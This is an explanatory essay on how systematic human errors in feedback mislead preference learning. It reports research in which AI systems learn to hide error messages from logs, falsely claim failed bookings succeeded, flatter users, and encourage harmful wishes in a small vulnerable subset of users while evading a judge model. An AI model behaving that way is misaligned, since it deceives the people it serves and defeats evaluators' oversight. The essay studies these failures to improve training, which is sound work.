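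Xu and colleagues tested language models on flips that depended on the pair of answers. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as the answers' length and how predictable their wording is. If the estimated rate is above one half, the method treats the label as evidence for the other answer, as it would a press from a person with swapped buttons. The table shows how often each trained model picked the better answer in a test set without added flips.

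| Model | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Single-rate correction | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

The single-rate correction helped the smaller model at 20% but did slightly worse than no correction for both models at 40%. Estimating a separate rate for each pair worked far better, but the test suited this method because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, using similar features. They did, however, let FA-DPO use only the length of the answers. Real mistakes may depend on something the developer hasn't thought to measure, such as whether the rater knows the subject.

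FA-DPO also assumes that wrong labels usually come from outside influences, such as distraction, and not from errors in people's judgement. It therefore treats the person as knowing which answer is better, as the noisy-button model does. It differs only in letting the chance of a slip vary from one pair of answers to the next.

### Setting aside unclear reactions

Many users don't rate answers, but their next message may show what they thought. Kongsilp studied whether a small language model could learn from such reactions every night, using only simulated users. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and a separate model classified the user's reactions as approval, disapproval or unclear. The shopping model trained on the attempts that seemed to earn approval and learned nothing from unclear reactions.

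Users' polite reactions to failures caused the most damage. In one case, the model bought nothing for a user who wanted loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. An early version of the reader gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs with that version, the model practically stopped buying anything after training on one to three such reactions on the first night.

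Kongsilp then changed the reader so that it first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good or bad. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misclassified as approval fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because the new reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers case.

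After two weeks, four of the five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 on tasks the model had not practised. Models trained on the true outcomes scored about 63, and all had started at around 13. The fifth run fell to zero after a single misread reaction. By day 60 the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had been real successes. They learned from only about two examples a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on the true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the small number of examples caused the decline, since runs with even fewer in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks.

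Ignoring unclear reactions is safer than counting them as approval, but it discards evidence. If users say a polite goodbye far more often after failures than after successes, that goodbye should lower the estimated probability that the attempt succeeded. Loftin and colleagues' dog-training agent used silence as evidence in the same way.

Reading users' reactions perfectly doesn't help when the users don't know whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp tested this with simulated customer service, where customers could not see the database that the model was supposed to change. They often gave sincere thanks after the model had made the wrong change or none at all. Of the conversations judged successful from the customers' reactions, 80% were failures. Over 30 days of training on these conversations, the larger of two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes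 also lowered its overall score, to 13%, so false approvals were not the only problem. On airline tasks, however, training on true outcomes raised the score from 28% to 35%, while training on customers' reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%.

Approval seemed to predict success in retail tasks but failure in airline tasks. Before any training, Kongsilp compared the reader's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. In retail, customers seemed to approve after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones, so approval should multiply the odds of success by about 8. In airline tasks, they seemed to approve after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones, so approval should divide the odds by 5. These figures rest on only 34 approvals in total, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Some airline requests should be refused, and a refusal is unlikely to please the customer.

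## When people approve what looks right

Kongsilp's customers thanked the model for changes it had never made because, from what they could see, it had succeeded. A decoder that treats such mistaken approvals as random errors can become almost certain of the wrong target after ten answers.

### Ten convincing failures

Suppose a person approves or rejects programs that an AI model has written. The decoder considers two possible targets, programs that work and programs that look as if they work, and gives them even odds. It assumes that the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the program.

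For most programs, a person's answer doesn't show whether the target is "works" or "looks as if it works". A program that works and looks fine deserves approval under both targets, and one that crashes immediately deserves rejection under both, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. A program that fails but looks as if it works does separate the targets, because it deserves rejection under the first and approval under the second.

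The person wants programs that work, but they approve 70% of convincing failures because they don't notice the fault. Ten convincing failures therefore get 7 approvals and 3 rejections. The decoder multiplies the odds that the target is "looks as if it works" by 9 for each approval and divides them by 9 for each rejection. With four more approvals than rejections, the odds reach 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1 in favor of the wrong target.

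Now give the decoder the true approval rates. Someone who wants working programs approves 70% of convincing failures, and someone who only cares about appearances approves 90%. An approval then multiplies the odds of "works" by 0.7/0.9, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.3/0.1:

(0.7/0.9)⁷ × (0.3/0.1)³ ≈ 0.172 × 27 ≈ 4.6

The same ten answers now favour the right target by about 4.6 to 1, because three of them are rejections, and someone who only cared about appearances would rarely reject a program that looked fine. The table compares four error models.

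| Assumed approval of convincing failures if the target is "works" | The same if the target is "looks as if it works" | Odds after 7 approvals and 3 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6,561 to 1 for "looks as if it works" |
| 25% | 75% | 81 to 1 for "looks as if it works" |
| 70% | 90% | 4.6 to 1 for "works" |
| 90% | 90% | Even |

In the last row, the person approves convincing failures equally often under either target, so the answers contain no information about which target is right. The second row shows that assuming more random error is a poor safeguard. In the Glasgow simulations, this assumption only slowed selection. Here it leaves the decoder less confident but still favoring the wrong target.

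More answers make the first decoder's error worse. After the person has approved 70 of 100 convincing failures, it gives odds of more than 10^38 to 1 for the wrong target. The decoder with the true rates gives odds of nearly 5 million to 1 for the right one.

If the person approves fewer than half of the convincing failures, rejections outnumber approvals in the long run and even the crude decoder ends up at the right target, but if they approve more than half, it ends up at the wrong one. This holds for any assumed error rate below 50%.

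The problem may not show up in the decoder's own records. Suppose the ten convincing failures come mixed with 90 ordinary programs, on which the person slips 9 times. If the decoder uses "looks as if it works" as its target, it counts 12 wrong answers in 100, close to the expected 10%, when the true number is 16. A decoder that estimates the error rate from its own conclusions, as ColorCode does, would not detect the problem. The flipped-label correction for ratings has the same weakness.

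### Where a misspecified decoder settles

When no target on the decoder's list predicts the answers correctly, the posterior concentrates, as answers accumulate, on the target whose predictions lie closest to the true distribution of answers. This holds if the prior gives that target some probability and no other target is equally close. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first analysis of this situation, in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for very large families of possibilities in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the result for a finite list like the decoder's.

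"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person really approves a share q of some kind of item and a target predicts a share p, the divergence is

D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits per answer

The person approves 70% of convincing failures. The first decoder's error model predicts 10% approval if the target is "works" and 90% if it is "looks as if it works". The actual rate diverges from these predictions by 1.49 bits and 0.22 bits respectively, so the wrong target gains an average of about 1.27 bits on the right one with each answer. Over ten answers the expected gain is 12.68 bits, which multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong target by about 6,561.

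Both predictions are wrong, but 90% is less wrong than 10%, so the decoder settles on "looks as if it works". Its growing confidence means only that the other target on the list fits even worse.

The damage from a slightly wrong error model depends on where the model is wrong. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small, deliberately constructed biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred aim. They also identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred aim is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, which makes a better model worth having even if it is imperfect.

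A wrong assumption about people's mistakes may matter more than the mistakes themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference given the kind of mistake a simulated person made with inference that always assumed a standard pattern of random error. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between kinds of mistake. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The standard method infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

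*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar mistake with a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in the flashy package. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person gives the worst possible feedback for their real aim, and the robot treats it as the best and moves towards the opposite of what they want.

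### A hidden error message

Training adds a further problem, because the model produces the items that people judge. Suppose people approve 90% of working programs, 70% of convincing failures and 10% of obvious ones. If 60% of a model's programs work and the rest fail obviously, it gets 58% approval. If only 40% of another model's programs work but the rest fail convincingly, it gets 78%, so training that rewards approval favours the second model.

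*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for people who see only part of what an AI system did. In a small example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The person sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a failed installation looks the same as no attempt. The person dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one, by a penalty r.

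The table gives the value of each outcome when r = 1 and the person thinks that a log mentioning only the drivers has a 50% chance of concealing a failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeeded | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed and the error is visible | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
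| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

The person can't distinguish the second outcome from the fourth, so they give both the average value, −2. This is better than the −4 for an honest failure, so the agent learns to hide errors. Hiding an error scores better than failing honestly whenever the person's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). At r = 1 that threshold is 83%, so someone who thinks the agent is probably hiding a failure can still reward it for doing so.

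Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system looks better than it is because people overestimate its results. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the system gives up real value to prevent people from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that if each course of events always produces the same observations, any suboptimal behaviour that standard training picks must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The people in this model have sensible beliefs and make only random errors in acting on them.

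### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this kind of problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

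In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

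How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the ratings. The episode therefore supports the claim that approval data can push a model towards flattery, but does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

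Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. Its measures in such tests included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users approve flattery, a test based on their approval will favour a flattering model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no formal evaluation tracked flattery, and OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

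### Ratings from millions of conversations

Meta measured a similar effect in live tests. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji. Users did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained the chatbot to earn more predicted hearts, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. When hearts had a small weight in training, users gave 9.7% more of them than before, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell. When the weight was three times as large, users gave 28% more hearts, and helpfulness fell further. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions.

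The chatbot became more cheerful, and when training put too much weight on hearts, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to get one. Poor prediction didn't cause this, since predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. More data would have improved the predictions, but it would not have made hearts a better measure of helpfulness.

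Misleading language can increase along with satisfaction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback increased the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In the study's Marketplace test, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

The largest set of real ratings comes from users of Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. In one typical pattern, the AI confirmed a user's suspicion that people were persecuting them. Fewer than 10% of the rated interactions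 could have any of these effects, but all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings differed depending on whether users seemed to notice the harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or moral judgments, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and wished they had trusted their own intuition.

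These data are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The bias also may not fully carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which scores replies during training and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the model's highest-scoring reply from as many as 32 did not much change how often disempowering replies appeared. Raw thumbs-up ratings seem to be a worse guide than a preference model that draws on other kinds of judgement, but this model didn't clearly protect against disempowering replies either.

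### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Approval of flattery is hard to score, because someone has to decide which replies were bad. An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used questions with known answers. It trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the reading task, the reward came from models of human judgement. For programming, it came from passing two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on tests like these. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program.

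| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models barely became more accurate. In both reading setups, training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers from below one half to above it. One half is also the turning point in the example of the ten convincing failures. A decoder that treated wrong approvals as random slips would have favoured the right target before training and the wrong one afterwards.

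The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program, whose fault was easier to find, passed 58%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and cast doubt on how far it applies to ordinary training. They found that the training code for the reading task had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), from an average of about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model, which was given none of the story, couldn't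 identify correct answers, so the language model could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result must therefore have depended on more than the shortened stories. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

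The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the size of the increase probably depended a lot on the setup, in which neither the model nor its judge could see the facts. Chandna and colleagues agree that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

### Two users in a hundred

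An important difference between ratings from users and from paid evaluators is that the model can often infer from the conversation what kind of user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how models use this information. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings using KTO, the method for single ratings that Kongsilp also discusses. Other language models played the users.

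In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking. As in the hidden installation failure, the model concealed an error from the person judging it, but here it did so through its reply instead of the log.

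In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some of them approved when it encouraged harmful wishes, such as a wish to use drugs. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them from as little as a description of their character, even without being told that they were gullible.

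A single error rate would barely show this. If the 2% approved every harmful reply and everyone else answered perfectly, no more than 2% of the ratings would be wrong. That is a very low error rate for a noisy button, but here the errors all favour the same behaviour towards the same people, and a model that can identify those people gains approval by learning to treat them that way.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a group of users in which 2% were vulnerable. The experiment shows that a model can treat most users well and a few very badly, and that average scores may not reveal it. Because the experiment used no real people, it doesn't show how common vulnerable users are or how they would react.

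### Would better-informed evaluators help?

The problem is arguably that evaluators have too little information, so developers should give them more. The worked example supports this. An evaluator who catches 60% of convincing failures instead of 30% will, on average, give ten of them 4 approvals and 6 rejections. With those answers, even the crude decoder favours the right target by 81 to 1. Evaluators only need to catch more than half of the failures that matter.

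Experiments support this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness, accuracy improved and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The repaired reading experiment also supports it, since the most important thing missing from the original was the full story. In Kongsilp's airline tasks, only training on true outcomes helped.

More effort doesn't always give people more information, though. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the people judging programs could run the code and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They still misjudged 45.7% of the trained model's programs, compared with 31.3% of the original's. Unlimited time might have helped, but the study didn't test that.

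Developers can also use a second AI model as an additional judge, as Williams and colleagues did to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched to another form of deception. Instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered, it steered users away from booking, which the judge was less likely to flag. Mixing in standard safety data was even less effective. When this data made up as much as 75% of the training set, the model still encouraged vulnerable users, although it scored better on safety tests.

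Some consequences can't be known when a user gives a rating. If an AI system drafts a well-written message to a user's former partner, even a careful user can't yet know how the partner will react. Asking for another rating later could let the user take that reaction into account. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

If developers can't show people more, they can try to model what people saw. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, giving the learning system an exact description of the person's beliefs. The system found the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can only be used to estimate an average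 value for the two outcomes. A system could infer that the person loves successful installations with suppressed errors, and more ratings of those logs wouldn't correct it.

Making people more suspicious can't replace showing them more of what the agent does. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the person wants the agent to install a package quietly, with a log that reports only errors. A successful installation leaves this log empty, but so does skipping the installation. The agent can also print a long report, which the person would rather not read. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and having to read the long report is 1 point worse for the person. If they think an empty log means success with a probability above 30%, training on their judgements teaches the agent to skip the installation. If they are more suspicious than that, it teaches the agent to print the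 long report. No level of trust teaches the agent to install the package quietly.

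## When people reject what is hard to check

People who can't properly check an AI's work may reject a change they would have wanted, because judging it takes too much effort. A programmer may reject a sound reorganisation of their code because it touches forty files, then accept a small fix that does less good. These errors are systematic because they depend on the size of the change. A decoder that treats the rejections as plain evidence of what the programmer wants will infer that the programmer dislikes the reorganisation.

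Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this error in the error model. Their assistant proposes changes to a piece of work, such as a program, a text or a design, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = σ(k × [V − r × g(d)])

V is the value gain, meaning how much better the work would be for the user with the change than without it. It is negative if the change would make the work worse. The distance d measures how far the proposal is from the current version, and g converts distance into the effort of checking. This effort is zero at distance zero and grows with distance. The number r sets how heavily the effort counts against a proposal for this particular user, and k sets how decisively the user responds to the balance of gain and cost. Finally, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a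 probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It gives 50% at x = 0, 95% at x = 3 and 5% at x = −3. So a user is more likely to accept than reject when the gain exceeds the cost of checking.

The formula comes from a theory of decisions made with limited mental effort, in which a person has a default response and spends effort to depart from it when another response is worth more. Zhu and colleagues assume that the default leans further towards rejection as the change gets larger. They cite evidence that people's attachment to the status quo grows with the size of the change, but they chose the exact form of the penalty themselves.

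### What a rejection is worth

Suppose k = 1, r = 0.5 and g is the square of the distance. The assistant proposes a change at distance 3, so the penalty for checking it is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A user who would gain 3 from the change accepts it with probability σ(3 − 4.5) = σ(−1.5), or 18%.

The decoder must infer whether the user would gain 3 or lose 3. The table compares a decoder that leaves out the effort of checking with one that uses the full formula.

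| Error model | Rejection if the user would gain 3 | Rejection if the user would lose 3 | Evidence from a rejection | Evidence from an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cost of checking | 4.7% | 95.3% | 20 to 1 for a loss | 20 to 1 for a gain |
| Includes it | 81.8% | 99.945% | 1.2 to 1 for a loss | 330 to 1 for a gain |

A user would probably reject this proposal whether it would help or hurt them, so a rejection gives almost no evidence about which is true. After three rejections of similar proposals, the first decoder calculates odds of about 8,100 to 1 that the user would lose from such changes, when the correct odds are 1.8 to 1. An assistant that relies on this decoder will stop offering them.

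An acceptance is much stronger evidence under the full formula, because users almost never accept such a large change if it would make them worse off. This holds only if users examine the change before accepting it.

### Learning from likely rejections

The assistant doesn't know r at the start, because users differ in how much effort checking takes. It has to learn r from their answers, and it learns more from answers to some proposals than to others.

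Suppose the value gain equals the distance and the other settings stay the same. At distance 2 the user would gain 2 and lose 2 to checking, so they are equally likely to accept or reject. ColorCode learns most from an even split, so this proposal might seem the most informative. The table compares this user with one whose r is 0.4, for whom checking is slightly easier.

| Distance | Acceptance if r = 0.5 | Acceptance if r = 0.4 | Information about r (at r = 0.5) |
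|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 35% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 0.3 |

The last column is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one response reveals about an unknown number. If p is the probability of acceptance, then

information about r = k² × g(d)² × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. But r multiplies g(d) in the formula for acceptance, so a small difference in r matters more when the change is large. From distance 2 to distance 3, g(d)² rises from 16 to 81, while p(1 − p) falls only from 0.25 to 0.15. Further out, both users reject nearly everything, so their answers give almost no information about r. Estimating r with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 25 answers at distance 2 and about 8 at distance 3.

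Zhu and colleagues proved that the most informative distance is always one where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided that the effort of checking grows without limit and faster than the gain. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore be slow to learn how much its user can check.

When ColorCode's split is even, the software can't predict the next click because it doesn't know which key the person wants, though the person knows which colour to press. At distance 2, by contrast, the user is undecided, so even an assistant that knew everything about them couldn't predict their answer any better.

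The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows what the change is worth to the user. If it does not, a low acceptance rate could mean either that the change would hurt the user or that the user finds it hard to check. A user who would gain 3 and has r = 0.5 accepts the distance-3 proposal as often as one who would lose 1.5 and checks changes without effort. However many times the assistant makes that one proposal, it cannot tell these users apart, so it has to try changes of different sizes.

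### Questions that are easy to answer

Robotics researchers were already considering how hard a question would be for a person to answer when choosing what to ask. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robot learns what someone wants by showing them possible movements and asking which is best. An established method picked the questions whose answers the robot could predict least. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), this method often produced a choice between two almost indistinguishable movements, so the person had no good reason to prefer either.

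Choosing questions by expected information gain, as BED-LLM does, avoids this. A choice between two nearly identical movements scores close to zero, because the person would pick each about half the time whatever they wanted. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the method as balancing what a correct answer would teach the robot against the person's ability to answer confidently.

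However, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires seeing decisions that are close for them, not just easy ones. If someone always takes a safer route when it adds one minute and never when it adds an hour, the most time they would give up for safety could be almost anything in between, and only harder choices would narrow it down.

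In the robot studies, a question is hard when the options are nearly equal, and people's answers are then close to random. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a proposal can be hard to check even when it is far better than the current version, and the person then predictably rejects it. Avoiding near-ties doesn't prevent these rejections. Accepting a proposal also changes the work, whereas answering a robot's question only gives the robot information, so an assistant has to consider progress on the work as well as what it learns.

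### Planning two proposals ahead

Zhu and colleagues built a planner, PROSE-PLAN, that accounts for both. It keeps a probability for every combination of the user's goal, r, and k. For each possible first proposal, it calculates how an acceptance or a rejection would change these probabilities and finds the best second proposal in each case. It then makes whichever first proposal has the highest expected value after two rounds.

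In the main test, a simulated user starts in a two-step corridor that splits into four branches of four steps each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one, and has five proposals to get the user there, each of which can be any position on the map. With r = 0.3, the end of the right branch is worth 9.5 more than the start, but the penalty for having to check a six-step leap is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so the user would accept that leap only 21% of the time. They would accept a move from the start to the middle of the branch 67% of the time, and from there they would accept the last two steps 94% of the time.

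The second test allows only two proposals. The user values the two possible goals at 5 and 4, and each goal has a halfway point. The user would readily accept either goal, so proposing one reveals little about which they prefer. The halfway point to the preferred goal is worth 1 and the other halfway point is worth −3, so the answer to a halfway proposal reveals much more. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended at the user's preferred goal.

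| Planner | Corridor, costly checking | Two-goal test |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next answer | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Looks two proposals ahead, but ignores what the first answer would teach it | 0.765 | 0.555 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| Looks two proposals ahead and knows the user's goal, r and k | 0.990 | 0.995 |

In the corridor, the short-sighted planner kept proposing the six-step leap until its last turn, and users accepted fewer than one in ten of these proposals. PROSE-PLAN used intermediate steps and succeeded more than twice as often. It had no advantage when checking was easy (r = 0.18), because the user would accept a leap to the right goal 95% of the time, making intermediate steps unnecessary.

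In the two-goal test, PROSE-PLAN always proposed a halfway point first and used the answer to choose the goal. The average final value to the user was 4.73, only slightly above the short-sighted planner's 4.53, because even the wrong goal was worth 4. When the wrong halfway point was worth −1 instead of −3, answers were less informative, and PROSE-PLAN went straight for a goal, with about the same success as the others.

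In the corridor (second row of the table), a planner that ignored what it would learn from the first answer beat PROSE-PLAN by 25 percentage points. Both planners updated their probabilities after each real answer and differed only in whether they anticipated these updates when planning. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in the corridor already produce informative answers, which makes the anticipation partly redundant. Redundancy would explain a tie, but it doesn't explain why PROSE-PLAN did so much worse.

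The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of accounting for how hard proposals are to check. The short-sighted planner in the table already used the full formula and learned each user's r and k. A similar planner with fixed, typical values did almost as well in the corridor, at 0.200. Two planners that ignored checking difficulty never reached the goal, but they chose proposals by average value, which kept them in the shared corridor because most branches were bad for any given user. No planner looked two proposals ahead while ignoring checking difficulty, which would have been the fairest comparison.

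All the users in these tests were simulated. They answered according to the formula that the planner assumed, so the results show what an assistant could gain if people answered this way.

### Do people reject larger changes?

Several studies of real decisions have found that people reject larger changes more often, but the differences are small. The largest study, *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.9 million edits suggested by less established users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reviewers vote on these edits, and they accepted 84% of them. Rejected edits changed 141 characters on average and accepted ones 69, but a randomly chosen rejected edit is larger than a randomly chosen accepted one only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half.

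The effort of checking doesn't seem to explain most of the rejections. When Shanto and colleagues examined 690 rejected edits by hand, the most common problem was that the edit made only minor formatting changes (36% of cases). More than half of the edits were easy to check but offered little real improvement. Zhu and colleagues' formula may also need a fixed penalty per proposal, since even a trivial edit takes time to review.

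Code written by AI agents shows a similar pattern. Agents submit it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 of these and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, again by a small margin. One maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pieces. But the unmerged requests also failed more automated tests, a bigger difference than the one in size, so maintainers may have rejected many large changes because they were faulty. In a sample of 600 unmerged requests, 38% had received no meaningful human review. Their size may have put reviewers off, or nobody may have been actively maintaining the project. A model with only accept and reject as responses would count all of these as rejections.

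*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and controlled for which agent had written each one and whether anyone had reviewed it. Larger changes were still less likely to be merged. The analysis didn't measure the changes' quality, so it can't show whether larger ones were merged less often because they were harder to check or because they added less value.

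Other studies found no effect of size. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, examined about 66,000 suggestions shown as grey text to 113 developers as they programmed. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ meaningfully in length. These suggestions are usually much shorter than a pull request, so checking them may rarely take enough effort to affect the decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix slow code. Among 111 fixes by GitHub's Copilot that maintainers had merged or closed without comment, the merged fixes were as large as the closed ones. The project's record of merging agents' requests mattered far more. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier requests accepted 33% of the fixes, compared with 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%.

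Size also can't explain why maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents' pull requests were smaller, yet maintainers merged 76.8% of them, compared with 82.8% of people's.

These studies mostly measure size in characters, lines or files, which may be a poor guide to how hard a change is to check. Renaming a variable in 200 places is easier to check than altering one line of a security rule. In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), the number of changed lines was only weakly related to how long maintainers took to merge a request. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a better measure of distance for code might account for dependencies between parts of the program.

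The assumption that people reject by default may also be wrong for some kinds of work. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI that inserted suggestions into their text. Some treated the suggestions as the default and kept those they only loosely agreed with, partly because judging a sentence took less effort than writing one. Zhu and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this, because r cannot be negative and effort can only make acceptance less likely.

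An experiment could separate how the effort of checking a change and the value of the change each affect reviewers' decisions. Researchers could take changes they know are right or wrong and write each in a compact version and a longer version that does the same thing. They would show each reviewer one version of each change at random, and give some reviewers tests or an explanation to make checking easier. If effort causes the rejections, reviewers should reject the longer versions of good changes more often, and the tests or explanations should reduce that difference. Researchers could also estimate r from half of each reviewer's answers and see whether it predicts the other half.

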